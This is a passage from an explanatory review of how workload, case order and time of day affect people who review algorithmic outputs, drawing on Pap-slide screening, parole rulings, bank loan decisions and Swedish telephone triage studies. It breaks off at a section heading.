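# How workload, case order and time of day affect human review of algorithmic outputs

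## What reviewers of algorithmic output do, and how a distortion shows

In human review of algorithmic output, a computer system proposes and a person decides. Cervical cancer screening is a well-documented example. In laboratories that use the ThinPrep Imaging System, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2003, a machine scans each Pap slide, a thin layer of cells from the cervix, and selects 22 small fields of view based on cell features and how dark the nuclei are. A cytotechnologist, a specialist in screening cells under the microscope, then uses a keypad to step through them. If none of the fields looks abnormal, the technologist may report the slide as negative. If any does, the technologist examines the whole slide, about 120 fields, according to the manufacturer's labelling, Cytyc's *ThinPrep Imaging System* (2002). Newer devices divide the work the same way.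 The FDA's *Genius™ Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius™ Cervical AI algorithm* describes machine-learning software that presents areas of interest on a digital image, while the reader still makes the diagnosis.

The algorithmic output is whatever the system shows the reviewer. For the Pap slide, it is a set of highlighted regions; elsewhere it may be a recommendation, a risk score, an alert or a ranked list of candidates. Reviewers accept an output when they follow it and override it when they decide against it. These terms fit a recommendation or an alert better than they fit the Pap slide, because the ThinPrep system gives no verdict to reject, and the technologist decides only whether to stop at 22 fields.

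That choice matters a great deal. Cytyc, the manufacturer, tested 33 slides on which a pathologist had already found cancer cells, and the 22 fields included abnormal cells on every slide. The test was small, and the slides were rich in disease. But *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010) cites a trial in which most of the missed cases were overlooked at this same step: at least one of the 22 fields showed the abnormal changes, but the technologist did not recognise them.

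A distortion occurs when a reviewer decides the same case differently for a reason unrelated to its merits. The three technologists whom Elsheikh and colleagues studied described an example to interviewers. They said that after their employer asked them to work faster, they began to treat reactive changes, which are benign responses of cells to irritation or infection, as normal. At their usual speed, they would have examined the rest of the slide after seeing such changes.

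Evidence of distortion has to come from comparing either two judgments of the same case or large groups of cases that differ only in when, or among which other cases, the reviewer saw them. A single mistake is not enough, because even a rested technologist can misread a difficult slide at nine in the morning.

### Five causes that run together

Suppose a technologist wakes at six, starts work at eight and misses an abnormal slide at four in the afternoon. By then the technologist has screened perhaps 90 slides, worked for most of eight hours and been awake for ten. The technologist is also at a particular point in the body's daily rhythm and may have just seen a long run of normal slides. Any of these factors could have caused the miss, and nearly all of them increase together during an ordinary working day.

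Workload, the number of cases, affects review mainly through the time available for each case. Time on task is the time, or the number of cases, since the reviewer began the session. The two can move in opposite directions. In the Elsheikh study, the daily average rose from 88 slides to 118 while the hours spent screening fell from 7.3 to 6.7. People detect fewer rare targets the longer they spend on a monitoring task, a decline called the vigilance decrement. According to *Fatigue in radiology*, psychologists first looked for it because radar operators became worse at spotting aircraft and ships the longer they watched.

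Hours awake and time of day have separate effects on performance. *Working around the Clock* describes a homeostatic process, which degrades performance the longer a person stays awake and is reversed by sleep, and a circadian process, which raises and lowers performance with the time of day. In people who work by day, the two roughly offset each other, so performance tends to stay stable and close to its best through the shift, whereas in night workers it typically declines steadily. *Work schedule characteristics and sleepiness*, a meta-analysis, found a similar pattern for sleepiness, which rose during night shifts, up to about the seventh hour, but not during day shifts. Self-rated sleepiness may miss other effects of sustained work, as the meta-analysis acknowledges. Still, if reviewers on an ordinary day shift do get worse by four o'clock, the body clock and the hours since waking are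 not the obvious causes.

Experiments can separate these causes. *The effect of time on task, sleep deprivation, and time of day* reports on people who drove in a simulator while progressively deprived of sleep. They spent more time outside the safe zone as their sleep loss grew. Their driving also varied with the time of day, and was worst near 09:00 and best near 17:00. Time on task had no significant effect on this measure (p = .148). Driving is very different from reading slides, but the result is a reason not to treat "late in the day" as equivalent to "tired".

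Recovery is a rougher test of whether an effect comes from time on task or time of day. *Dynamics in typewriting performance reflect mental fatigue during real-life office work* cites research in which a short break reverses time-on-task effects and a night's rest reverses time-of-day effects. The claim about sleep is imprecise, because sleep resets the hours awake, while the time of day changes whether or not anyone sleeps.

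An order effect is a change in the decision on a case caused by its place in a sequence or by the cases before it. It can occur without tiredness, since a fresh reviewer may judge a borderline slide more harshly after three clean ones. The Elsheikh interviews include a crude form of carry-over, in which technologists working at high speed occasionally could not tell whether the yeast they remembered was on the current slide or on one from two slides earlier.

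Studies that rely on working records often cannot separate the effects of workload, case order and time of day, and literature reviews sometimes group them together. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* lists the length of time spent deciding under "time of the day". *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* reports that seniors in an emergency radiology department corrected night reports no more often than day reports. But the radiologists wrote 20.22 reports an hour at night and 26.12 by day, so the lighter load at night may have hidden any effect of the hour.

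The cases can change as well. Case mix means the kinds of cases that arrive at a given time or place in the queue, and prevalence means the share of them that contain what the reviewer is looking for. If a clinic sends its urgent samples first, reviewers will correctly call more cases abnormal in the morning.

### The default response

In most review systems, one response, the default, takes the reviewer less effort than the others. In the ThinPrep task, the default is to sign the slide out as negative. The FDA's *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload* (2010) counts a slide seen only at its selected fields as half a slide towards a technologist's daily limit of 100, and a slide that goes on to full review as one and a half. Gutierrez (2016), in *Cytology Workload Issues*, converts these into 2.4 and 7.2 minutes. These times were calculated by dividing an eight-hour day by the limit,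 not measured, but their ratio suggests that full review triples the work.

Decision fatigue is the hypothesis that making many decisions in a row pushes later ones towards the default response. In *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions*, Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024) define it as a gradual shift towards decisions that take less cognitive effort. They assumed that prescribing antibiotics, benzodiazepines and opioids is easier than withholding them, so they predicted that doctors would prescribe more of these drugs as the day went on.

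On this account, the direction of the change depends on the job. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* describes two well-known findings: an Israeli parole board gave fewer favourable rulings later in a session, and primary care doctors prescribed more antibiotics later in a shift. Researchers have explained both by a tendency to choose the easy answer, which is refusal in court and a prescription in the surgery. As nurses who advise callers by telephone tire, they become more likely to arrange for the caller to see someone else, according to research cited in *Lengthy Shifts and Decision Fatigue in Out‐of‐Hours Primary Care*.

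If the hypothesis holds for algorithmic output, tired reviewers should favor whichever response takes less effort. They should accept more recommendations when approval takes one click and rejection requires a written reason. Some of the extra acceptances would be automation bias, which means following an algorithm's output when available evidence shows it to be wrong. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes this tendency as strongest under time pressure or high workload. Tired reviewers should also override more alerts when dismissing one takes a click and acting on it means changing a prescription. Hospitals call a similar pattern alert fatigue, a fall in responses that people attribute to the number or repetition of alerts. A study that finds rising acceptance in one system may therefore be consistent with a study that finds rising overrides in another.

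That flexibility is also the idea's weakness. If researchers decide which response was the easy one after seeing the results, a change in either direction will confirm the idea. Effort can also be measured in more than one way. Referring a caller onwards may take longer than giving advice, yet spare the nurse a hard judgement. The hypothesis is testable only if someone names the default response beforehand. Even then, tired reviewers might simply become worse at telling good outputs from bad, without favouring any particular answer.

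### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, distinguishes between those two possibilities. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who check AI outputs for errors, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task.

The theory supposes that each output gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness, faint or strong, and that the reviewer overrides when the impression passes a cut-off. Wrong outputs give stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap, so no cut-off avoids every mistake. Overriding a wrong output is a hit, and overriding a right one is a false alarm. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions of the two groups in units of their standard deviation. Stanislaw and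 Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formula:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For example, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28. A d′ of zero means the reviewer cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion is how much evidence the reviewer requires before overriding. Its usual measure, c, is the negative of the average of the same two z-values, and a positive c means the reviewer leans against overriding.

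Take 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. In the morning the reviewer overrides 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. In the afternoon the reviewer catches only 65% of the wrong ones. That fall has at least two possible explanations:

| | Morning | Afternoon, only the criterion moved | Afternoon, sensitivity fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden, of 50 | 40 (80%) | 32.5 (65%) | 32.5 (65%) |
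| Right outputs overridden, of 950 | 95 (10%) | about 39 (4%) | 95 (10%) |
| d′ | 2.12 | 2.12 | 1.67 |
| c | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| All outputs overridden | 13.5% | about 7% | 12.8% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 10 | 17.5 | 17.5 |

In both afternoons, 17.5 wrong outputs pass, up from 10 before. If the criterion had moved, a supervisor who watches only the acceptance rate would see it climb from 86.5% to about 93% and would probably ask questions. If sensitivity had fallen, the rate would rise only to 87.2%. Chance alone produces differences of that size between two batches of 1,000, so the harm would go unnoticed. The rate can also change when the reviewer has not. If the afternoon batch had held 100 wrong outputs, the same reviewer's overrides would have risen to 17%.

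(The rise in c in the last column is a matter of geometry. The reviewer has kept the same cut-off against right outputs, but c counts from the midpoint between the two groups, and the groups have moved closer together.)

The remedy depends on which explanation holds. A reviewer whose criterion has drifted can recover the morning's results by returning to the morning's standard. If the reviewer's d′ has dropped to 1.67 instead, catching 80% of the wrong outputs again would require overriding about 20% of the right ones, or about 195 rather than the earlier 95. Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual reason is a change in response bias, their term for where the criterion lies, which has led to remedies that would fail if declining sensitivity were the cause. The Pap slide technologists also seem to have moved their criterion,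 since they told interviewers that their threshold for atypia rose, though hurried looking could have reduced their sensitivity as well.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found that AI advice shifted people's criterion without significantly changing their overall accuracy or d′. In the study, 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in word puzzles. Some worked unaided, and others received recommendations prepared with GPT-4 that were right 70% of the time. Compared with working unaided, a recommendation alone lowered c by 0.19, and one with an explanation lowered it by 0.34, so participants who received recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was present. In both of these groups, the criterion also fell between the first ten puzzles and the last ten. Because participants received feedback on the first ten but not the last ten, this fall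 can't be attributed specifically to time on task.

d′ is independent of the criterion only if the impressions in both groups follow normal curves of equal spread. The 4% in the table depends on this assumption, which Stanislaw and Todorov note cannot be tested with plain yes-or-no decisions. Studies also differ in what they count as a hit or a false alarm, which affects how their figures can be compared. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts following correct advice as a hit and following incorrect advice as a false alarm. The morning reviewer's d′ would still be 2.12 under that scheme, but c would change sign. Benk and Miller count a hit when the participant detects a theme that is present, whatever the AI recommended, so their criterion is not a criterion for overriding the AI.

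Medical papers also cause confusion because they use "sensitivity" to mean the share of diseased cases that the reader finds. "Detection rate" is a less ambiguous name for that share, which falls in both of the afternoons above. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) use the medical sense in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* when they describe the vigilance decrement as a decrease in sensitivity or an increase in specificity (the share of healthy cases that the reader correctly clears).

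### Direct and indirect evidence

All of these measures require knowing which outputs were wrong, and in routine work nobody knows this at the time. Some institutions seed the queue with cases whose answers they know, but few researchers have used such methods to follow reviewers of algorithmic output through a day. Much of the relevant research is instead about judges, family doctors, telephone nurses, and radiologists reading without software.

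The ThinPrep study and the experiment by Benk and Miller provide direct evidence because they examined people reviewing algorithmic output, although the experiment used word puzzles, which are not much like clinical work. The parole and antibiotic findings are indirect evidence because they concern unaided judgment. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) also provides indirect evidence, a null result from a national telephone advice service.

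Indirect evidence can show that a cause can shift human decisions. It is a weak guide to the size of the shift when reviewers see an algorithm's output first, and under the default-response hypothesis it may not even show the direction, because the software determines which answer is easy. *Fatigue in radiology* similarly notes that laboratory studies of vigilance, which mostly test novices for up to an hour, may have limited relevance to radiologists because the expertise, the task and its importance differ.

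Direct evidence can also be weak. Elsheikh and colleagues observed only three technologists, in one laboratory, for eight weeks. All three knew that colleagues would rescreen every slide, which the researchers concede may have made them less careful. A large indirect study that assigned cases at random could be stronger evidence on whether time of day matters, but weaker evidence on how it affects someone looking at 22 fields that a machine has chosen.

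## The decision fatigue hypothesis and its tests

The idea of decision fatigue comes from the strength model of self-control, a theory of willpower proposed by the psychologist Roy Baumeister. In this model, people regulate their behaviour by drawing on a limited store of mental resources, and each effort leaves less for the next. Psychologists call the resulting state ego depletion. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* traces decision fatigue to this model and treats each decision as using up some of the store.

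### The mechanism and its rivals

Under the decision fatigue hypothesis, a long run of hard cases during a working day drains the decider's store of mental energy, because each case requires finding the relevant information, weighing the options and imagining how each would turn out. The depleted person then avoids further weighing and settles for the default response. Rest refills the store, and decisions should return to their earlier pattern. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* gives the example of German car buyers customising an Audi, who were more likely to accept the configurator's default options after working through a complex series of choices.

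Direct tests of ego depletion have given the strength model little support. In 2016 Martin Hagger and colleagues had 23 laboratories run the same depletion experiment and found an average difference of 0.04 standard deviations between depleted and rested participants (Cohen's d = 0.04). With an effect that small, a depleted participant picked at random would do worse than a rested one about 51% of the time, compared with 50% if depletion had no effect. Kathleen Vohs and colleagues published another multi-laboratory test in 2021, and *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* counts both among the preregistered failures to replicate the effect. (Researchers preregister a study by publishing its hypotheses and analysis before they see the data.) These failures remove the main reason to expect an effect to appear quickly, but they do not rule out an effect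 of eight hours' work, because depletion experiments use short tasks.

*Intensive care physicians' experiences of decision fatigue* describes two other accounts of fatigue that don't assume a store of mental resources runs out. In one, people feel short of mental resources, even if they are not, and narrow their attention to immediate goals. In the other, fatigue is a useful signal that effort would bring more benefit elsewhere. A tired reviewer can then still decide well but has less reason to try, so a warning that the next case is important should restore careful work, which it would not do if a store of mental resources had run out.

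Two further explanations do not involve fatigue. The first is time pressure. A doctor who is running forty minutes late may write a prescription because it ends the appointment, and would do the same at nine in the morning if the clinic were already behind. The second is planned scheduling. If a receptionist books complicated patients first, or a judge avoids starting a long case just before lunch, decisions will change through the session even though the decision-maker's standards stay the same. The best-known study of decision fatigue has been challenged on this second point.

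### The parole study

In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso examined parole rulings in Israel. They analysed more than 1,000 decisions that eight experienced judges made on 50 days over ten months, according to Columbia Business School's *How extraneous factors impact judicial decisionmaking* (2011). The judges took two food breaks a day, dividing each day into three sessions. Within each session, the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero, then returned abruptly to about 65% after a break. Danziger and colleagues concluded that legally irrelevant factors can sway judges.

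The conclusion depends on the cases at the end of a session being like those at the start. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected in 2011 that the order was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer tended to come towards the end of a session, and they win parole less often regardless of when the board hears them. Danziger and colleagues replied in print that the pattern persisted when they controlled for legal representation.

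In 2016, after that reply, Andreas Glöckner raised a different problem. He used a simulation to show that a judge who manages time sensibly can produce a decline in approvals without tiring. For this to happen, approvals have to take longer than refusals, according to *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* (Baer and Schnall, 2021). The number of cases in a session also has to vary, and it did because the judge chose when to stop, according to National Geographic's *Justice is served, but more so after lunch*.

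In an invented example, a judge has one hour before lunch. Half the cases deserve parole and take ten minutes each, the other half deserve refusal and take five, and they arrive in random order. The judge decides every case correctly, can tell from the file how long the next one will take, and goes to lunch if that case would not fit into the time left.

| Place in the session | 1st to 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th | 10th | 11th | 12th |
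|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable rulings | 50% | 47.5% | 39% | 28% | 18% | 8% | 0% |

The judge can reach a twelfth case only if all twelve are refusals, which take five minutes each, so the approval rate for twelfth cases is zero. After lunch the rate jumps back to 50%. Few sessions get that far, and only about one in eighteen includes a tenth ruling. A graph of approval rates by place in the session would not show this unless it also gave the number of cases at each place.

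Glöckner disputes the size of the effect, but the argument does not rule out a smaller decline caused by fatigue, hunger or boredom. Andersson and colleagues also describe the wider debate as mainly a claim that the original estimate was too large, and they mention an unpublished replication that found a weaker effect. Later studies of judges have reached conflicting conclusions. The fall from 65% to nearly zero is therefore a poor guide to how much a reviewer's decisions might change between breaks.

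### Loan officers at a bank

Baer and Schnall looked for decision fatigue in a setting where the quality of a decision could be checked later. They studied requests from businesses to restructure loans, which usually means easier terms for a customer who is struggling to pay. If the bank agrees, it gives up some of what it was owed, but it may avoid losing much more. In March 2016 the bank's log held 95,041 requests. An algorithm decided the 64,950 with straightforward risk profiles and passed the rest to people. Baer and Schnall analysed 26,501 decisions by the 30 full-time credit officers. These officers worked alongside the algorithm but did not check its decisions, so the study provides only indirect evidence about human review of algorithmic output.

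The officers approved 39.95% of requests, and Baer and Schnall treated rejection as the default decision. They used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of approval, to adjust for the size of the loan, the company's size and credit rating, whether the company had missed a payment, and which officer decided. For a typical application, the estimated chance of approval was 36.27% before 11:00. It was 4.22 percentage points lower between 13:00 and 14:00, returned to near the morning level from 15:00 to 17:00, and was 3.77 points below the morning level after 17:00. Officers usually took lunch between 13:00 and 15:00, so the dip and recovery are consistent with fatigue followed by rest.

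The bank's data are an imperfect test of the decision fatigue hypothesis, however. The bank's system recorded when an officer registered a decision but not breaks or other work, so the study used time of day as a proxy for fatigue. It is also questionable whether rejection was the default. The records did not separate outright rejections from rejections with a counterproposal, and drafting a counterproposal does not sound like the option that takes least effort. The regression predicted approvals only moderately well (an area under the curve of 0.724, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so morning and midday applications may have differed in ways that were not recorded. Baer and Schnall argue that neither the case-ordering objection nor Glöckner's applies to their data.

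Outcomes for customers varied far more between officers than between hours of the day. The largest hourly coefficient was −0.188, while two officers of the same rank differed by 2.265 on the same scale.

To estimate the financial cost of the pattern, Baer and Schnall first calculated how many more requests the officers would have approved if they had decided all of them as they did before 11:00. Their model put 1,018 additional requests above the cut-off for approval. The officers had already approved 449 of these, which left 569. (A cruder calculation from the hourly rates gave 522.) A second regression estimated how much approval raised the chance that a customer would repay. It predicted that 32 more of the 569 loans would have been repaid if the requests had been approved. They then multiplied each loan's gain in probability of repayment by the amount owed and added the results, which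 gave $509,023 for the month.

That figure assumes that the midday dip is real and that approval causes repayment. Customers repaid 52.62% of the loans that officers restructured and 38.71% of those they refused, but officers who were good at recognising who was likely to pay would produce a gap like this even if approval had no effect. The second regression adjusts for the risk factors in the bank's records, but not for anything else the officers noticed. If they noticed much that the records omit, the estimate of 32 extra repayments is too high. The total also depends heavily on a few large loans. It works out at about $15,900 for each additional repayment, while the median balance was $3,570.

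### Triage calls in Sweden

Andersson and colleagues tested the hypothesis on calls to 1177, Sweden's national telephone service for medical advice. Specialist nurses question callers and rate how soon each one needs to be seen in person, from 0 ("wait") to 4 ("immediately"). A nurse handles 21 calls in a typical shift of six to eight hours. The system assigns calls to nurses in a nearly random order, so they cannot save the simple ones for the end of the day.

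The research was a Registered Report, a format in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before the researchers obtain the data. The researchers developed their plan using 203,100 judgments from 2019 and 2020. The confirmatory data came from the autumns of 2021 and 2022 and covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses. The main tests used only between 2,779 and 9,648 of these calls, because the researchers kept only those that allowed a clean comparison.

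The cleaner of the two comparisons used overlapping shifts. On weekday afternoons, nurses who had started between 06:00 and 09:00 were still answering calls when the afternoon shift came on. The early nurses had been at work for an average of 6.5 hours and had taken 25.6 calls, compared with 0.6 hours and 4.2 calls for the afternoon nurses. Both groups took calls from the same stream of callers at the same time of day, so time of day and case mix, which confound much of this research, were nearly equal. Mostly the same people worked both shifts on different days. The other comparison was between calls just before and just after a break of 8 to 40 minutes, in busy periods with at least five calls on each side of the break.

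#### What counted as a default

The researchers derived their predictions from rational inattention, a theory in economics that treats attention as something people spend. A nurse can always ask another question, but each one costs effort, and fatigue raises the cost. In the theory's standard form, the probability of choosing rating *a* for a particular call is

P(a) = p(a) · e^(v(a)/λ) ÷ Σ p(b) · e^(v(b)/λ)

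where p(a) is how often the nurse gives that rating overall, v(a) is how good the rating would be for this caller, and λ is the cost of information. The sum runs over all the available ratings. When λ is small, the facts of the call decide the answer. As λ grows, habit takes over.

Suppose there are only two ratings, that 60% of callers should be seen within 24 hours and 40% urgently, and that a correct rating is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. If λ doubles from 0.5 to 1, the share of calls rated "within 24 hours" rises from 63% to 72%, and the share of urgent callers the nurse rates as urgent falls from 81% to 52%. In this model, sensitivity falls and the criterion moves towards the default at the same time.

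The first prediction was that tired nurses would choose their personal default more often. This was the rating a nurse gave most often to other calls of the same kind, such as chest pain. The nurse had to have at least eight other calls of that kind, and the researchers excluded ties. The second prediction was that tired nurses would rate calls as more urgent on average, since sending a caller to be seen is safer than investigating further by telephone. These predictions can conflict, because a nurse whose usual rating for back pain is "wait" cannot both return to that rating and rate such callers as more urgent.

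#### Results

| Comparison | Choosing the personal default (odds ratio) | Urgency rating (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| End of early shift against start of late shift | 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | 0.050 (−0.002 to 0.102) |
| Before a break against after it | 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) | −0.041 (−0.103 to 0.020) |

An odds ratio above 1, or a d above 0, would support the decision fatigue hypothesis. The brackets show 95% credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95% probability, given the model and its starting assumptions. Both estimates for the shift comparison are slightly in the direction of fatigue, and both for breaks are slightly in the opposite direction. The nurses' use of outside advice did not change noticeably either. Calls were a little longer before breaks but a little shorter at the end of the early shift, so call length gave no consistent sign of fatigue.

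Andersson and colleagues judged the hypothesis by Bayes factors, each of which is the ratio of how well two hypotheses predict the data. They decided beforehand to treat a ratio above 10 as conclusive. In all four tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted effect. For personal defaults, the ratios were about 67 in the shift comparison and 26 in the break comparison. For urgency, they were about 22 and 48, respectively.

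These ratios overstate the evidence against fatigue in the shift comparison. A Bayes factor depends on the effect sizes researchers consider plausible before seeing the data, and the stated assumption was a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. Because the urgency scale has only five points, that assumption puts most of the probability on impossibly large effects, so a small observed effect counts too heavily against the fatigue hypothesis. The study was designed to detect d = 0.20, or about 0.28 points on the scale. If that figure replaces the 10, a rough recalculation from the published estimates gives a ratio of about 1.4 in favour of fatigue for urgency in the shift comparison, which is no evidence either way. The ratio for personal defaults in the same comparison drops to little more than 2 in favour of no effect. Both break comparisons still favour no effect by more than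 10 to 1.

The intervals are much less sensitive to this choice and are the better summary. The largest urgency effect inside the interval for the shift comparison is d = 0.102, or about 0.14 points, equivalent to a nurse rating one caller in seven one level higher after six more hours of work. At the upper limit for personal defaults, a nurse who chose the default for 48% of calls at the start of a shift would choose it for about 53% near the end. The researchers had set d = 0.20 as their target because it was half the effect in an earlier study of surgeons, in which the proportion of patients scheduled for an operation fell from about 0.4 to 0.2 over a half-day. The Swedish data make an effect of d = 0.20 very unlikely in this setting, but a smaller one remains possible.

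In the same data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 08:00, 19.3% at around 18:00 and 21.1% at around midnight. Earlier studies have treated such patterns as decision fatigue, and this one could easily have been reported the same way. Andersson and colleagues think the more likely cause is a change in who calls, for instance when primary care clinics close for the day.

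#### Objections

In Communications Psychology's *Peer Review File*, reviewers Julia Allan and Mona Maier, who have both published evidence for decision fatigue, liked the shift comparison in principle but doubted that it separated tired nurses from fresh ones. Under its rules, a late-shift nurse could be taking a first call at 13:00 or be hours into a run of calls by 17:00. The averages of 4.2 and 25.6 calls largely resolve this doubt, and the reviewers later called the researchers' clarification reassuring. The reviewers also pointed out that the researchers had inferred breaks from gaps between calls, so some "breaks" may have been paperwork. The researchers had planned to count gaps of up to 60 minutes but lowered the limit to 40 after the reviewers suggested a shorter one.

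The Swedish results are harder to reconcile with Allan's own study of nurses on another national telephone helpline. For each call since the last break, the odds that a nurse would arrange for the caller to see another health professional the same day rose by 5.5%, which compounds to about 31% over five calls, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2023). The total number of calls and the time since the start of the shift made no significant difference. If breaks reset fatigue, the Swedish comparison of shifts could miss the effect, because the early-shift nurses had usually had lunch. The Swedish comparison of calls before and after breaks is then the relevant test, but it is weaker than the shift comparison. It has fewer calls, and where a nurse took only five calls between two breaks, the calls "before" the second break were no further from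 a rest than the calls "after" it. Still, both of its estimates are in the opposite direction from what the fatigue hypothesis predicts.

The nurses worked with decision-support software, which Andersson and colleagues describe as a symptom-based system that structures the call and is part of the normal process. This makes the setting closer to algorithmic review than the parole board was, but the researchers had no data on how nurses used the software and did not measure how often they accepted or overrode its output. The software may have contributed to the null result if it led tired nurses through the same questions as fresh ones. It also makes a nurse's personal default harder to interpret, because the nurse's most common rating for chest pain might be a habit or might be the rating the software usually leads to.

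### The 45% figure

A single null result has to be weighed against a large literature. For their preregistered *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025) searched eight databases, screened 14,740 records and included 82 publications, 72 of them quantitative. Of the cases that tested the hypothesis quantitatively, 45% showed significant decision fatigue effects, spread across diagnosis, test ordering, prescribing and treatment. The abstract counts "cases" rather than studies, and a study of several kinds of decision can presumably supply more than one. For family doctors, for example, the reviewers found convincing evidence of an effect on prescribing antibiotics but not opioids or benzodiazepines.

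A 45% rate of significant results is consistent with decision fatigue that is always present, whether its effect is small or large. A result is statistically significant when data at least as extreme would be unlikely if there were no effect, conventionally less than 5% of the time. Whether a study reaches that threshold depends on the size of the effect and the number of decisions studied. Suppose that fatigue always raises a prescribing rate from 40% to 42%. Studies that compare 4,000 early decisions with 4,000 late ones would find a significant difference about 45% of the time. If fatigue instead raised the rate from 40% to 50%, an effect five times as large, studies with only 165 decisions in each group would find a significant difference about as often.

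The count has other weaknesses. If fatigue never had an effect and every researcher ran one planned test, only about 5% of results would be significant, so 45% is too many for chance alone. But the excess could also come from a preference for positive findings in publishing, from researchers trying several definitions of the easy option, or from case mix, which can produce a significant trend in a very large dataset. The Swedish calls could have been counted as a success if the researchers had analysed urgency by time of day, or as a failure on the comparison they planned. A non-significant result is also ambiguous, since the study may have been too small to detect an effect.

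Maier and colleagues found that researchers defined decision fatigue inconsistently and measured it inadequately, and they combined the findings in a narrative synthesis. An average effect size would be more useful, but it would require studies that measure roughly the same thing. To make later studies more consistent, they proposed a common definition, which ties the shift towards easier decisions to the effort that earlier decisions required. *Decision volume and temporal workload structure as dissociable correlates of fatigue* interprets decision fatigue in this sense as a change in how people decide rather than a simple increase in errors.

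## Workload: how many outputs there are to review

A reviewer who receives more outputs in a day has to spend less time on each, work longer or leave some unreviewed. Elsheikh and colleagues tested the effect of workload on accuracy most directly, by comparing what three cytotechnologists found and missed when they reviewed Pap slides at increasing speeds.

### Pap slides at increasing speed

The three technologists worked at an Indianapolis laboratory that processed about 90,000 Pap slides a year with the ThinPrep Imaging System. They had 2.5, 7.5 and 18.5 years of experience, and the least experienced was the slowest. For eight weeks the laboratory freed them from all other duties, including clerical checks that usually took about a minute per slide. They screened 9,667 slides.

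For the first three weeks, the technologists worked at their usual speed. For the next three, the researchers encouraged them to screen as fast as they could while still feeling safe. In the last two weeks, each technologist had a target about 15% above their own average from the previous three weeks. The researchers stressed that this was an expectation and not a quota, but the technologists set themselves a quota, and two used a timer to keep pace.

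Between the first phase and the last, the technologists' average workload rose from 87.8 to 118.5 slides a day, and their time per slide fell from 5.0 to 3.7 minutes. The share of slides they gave a full manual review fell from 25.2% to 20.1%, and the share they called abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3%. Colleagues rescreened every slide. The false-negative fraction, the share of abnormal slides that the technologist had passed as normal, rose from 3.8% to 7.0% (P = .08).

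| Technologist | Slides a day, first and last phase | Slides fully reviewed, first and last phase | Slides called abnormal, all three phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (slowest) | 79, 110 | 30.8%, 27.2% | 10.4%, 12.1%, 9.8% |
| 2 | 87, 118 | 20.4%, 15.2% | 9.0%, 8.0%, 7.8% |
| 3 (fastest) | 98, 128 | 23.2%, 19.1% | 11.7%, 8.2%, 8.5% |

The drop in full reviews is the best-supported result because it occurred with all three technologists and was statistically significant (P < .001). They therefore saved time partly by choosing the default response more often.

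The drop in abnormal findings is less certain than its published P value (also below .001) suggests, because the paper gives two different counts of abnormal slides for the last phase. The individual technologists' figures add up to 267 of 3,107 slides (8.6%), while the combined figures give 300 (9.7%). Neither matches the published 8.3%. If 267 is right, the recalculated P values are about .02 for the drop in abnormal findings and .04 for the rise in misses. If 300 is right, they are about .33 and .08, and the evidence that faster screening reduced detection is weak.

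Elsheikh and colleagues also tripled the number of missed cases, on the grounds that rescreening catches only about 30% of errors, and report that the rise in misses then becomes highly significant (P < .01). The true number of misses was probably higher than the rescreeners found, but the researchers observed 11 in one phase and 21 in the other. Tripling those counts makes the comparison look more precise without adding any observations.

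#### Signs of a stricter criterion

Virus test results give some idea of how the technologists' judgment changed. Technologists call cells atypical when they look suspicious but not clearly precancerous, and the laboratory can then test the sample for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancers. Atypical calls fell from 6.7% of slides to 4.9%. The share of these that tested positive for HPV rose from 47.6% to 58.6% (P = .04).

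A reviewer who becomes stricter stops flagging the least convincing cases first, so the calls that remain are more often right. If the technologists had only become worse at telling suspicious cells from harmless ones, the HPV-positive share should have fallen. Calculated from the published percentages, HPV-positive atypical calls fell from 32 per 1,000 slides in the first phase to 29 in the last, while HPV-negative calls fell from 35 to 20. Most of the drop was therefore in samples without the virus, where the risk of cancer is low. The technologists reported that their threshold for atypia rose with their speed, which also suggests they became stricter.

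However, the HPV result is one of nine comparisons between the phases, and a change in which women came for screening could also have produced it. It also does not rule out some loss of sensitivity alongside the stricter criterion. Low-grade lesions, which have easily recognised features, stayed at just under 2% of slides. High-grade lesions, which are more dangerous, fell from 0.9% to 0.7%, but with only 24 cases in each phase the study could not show whether the decline was real (P = .37).

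#### What three technologists can show

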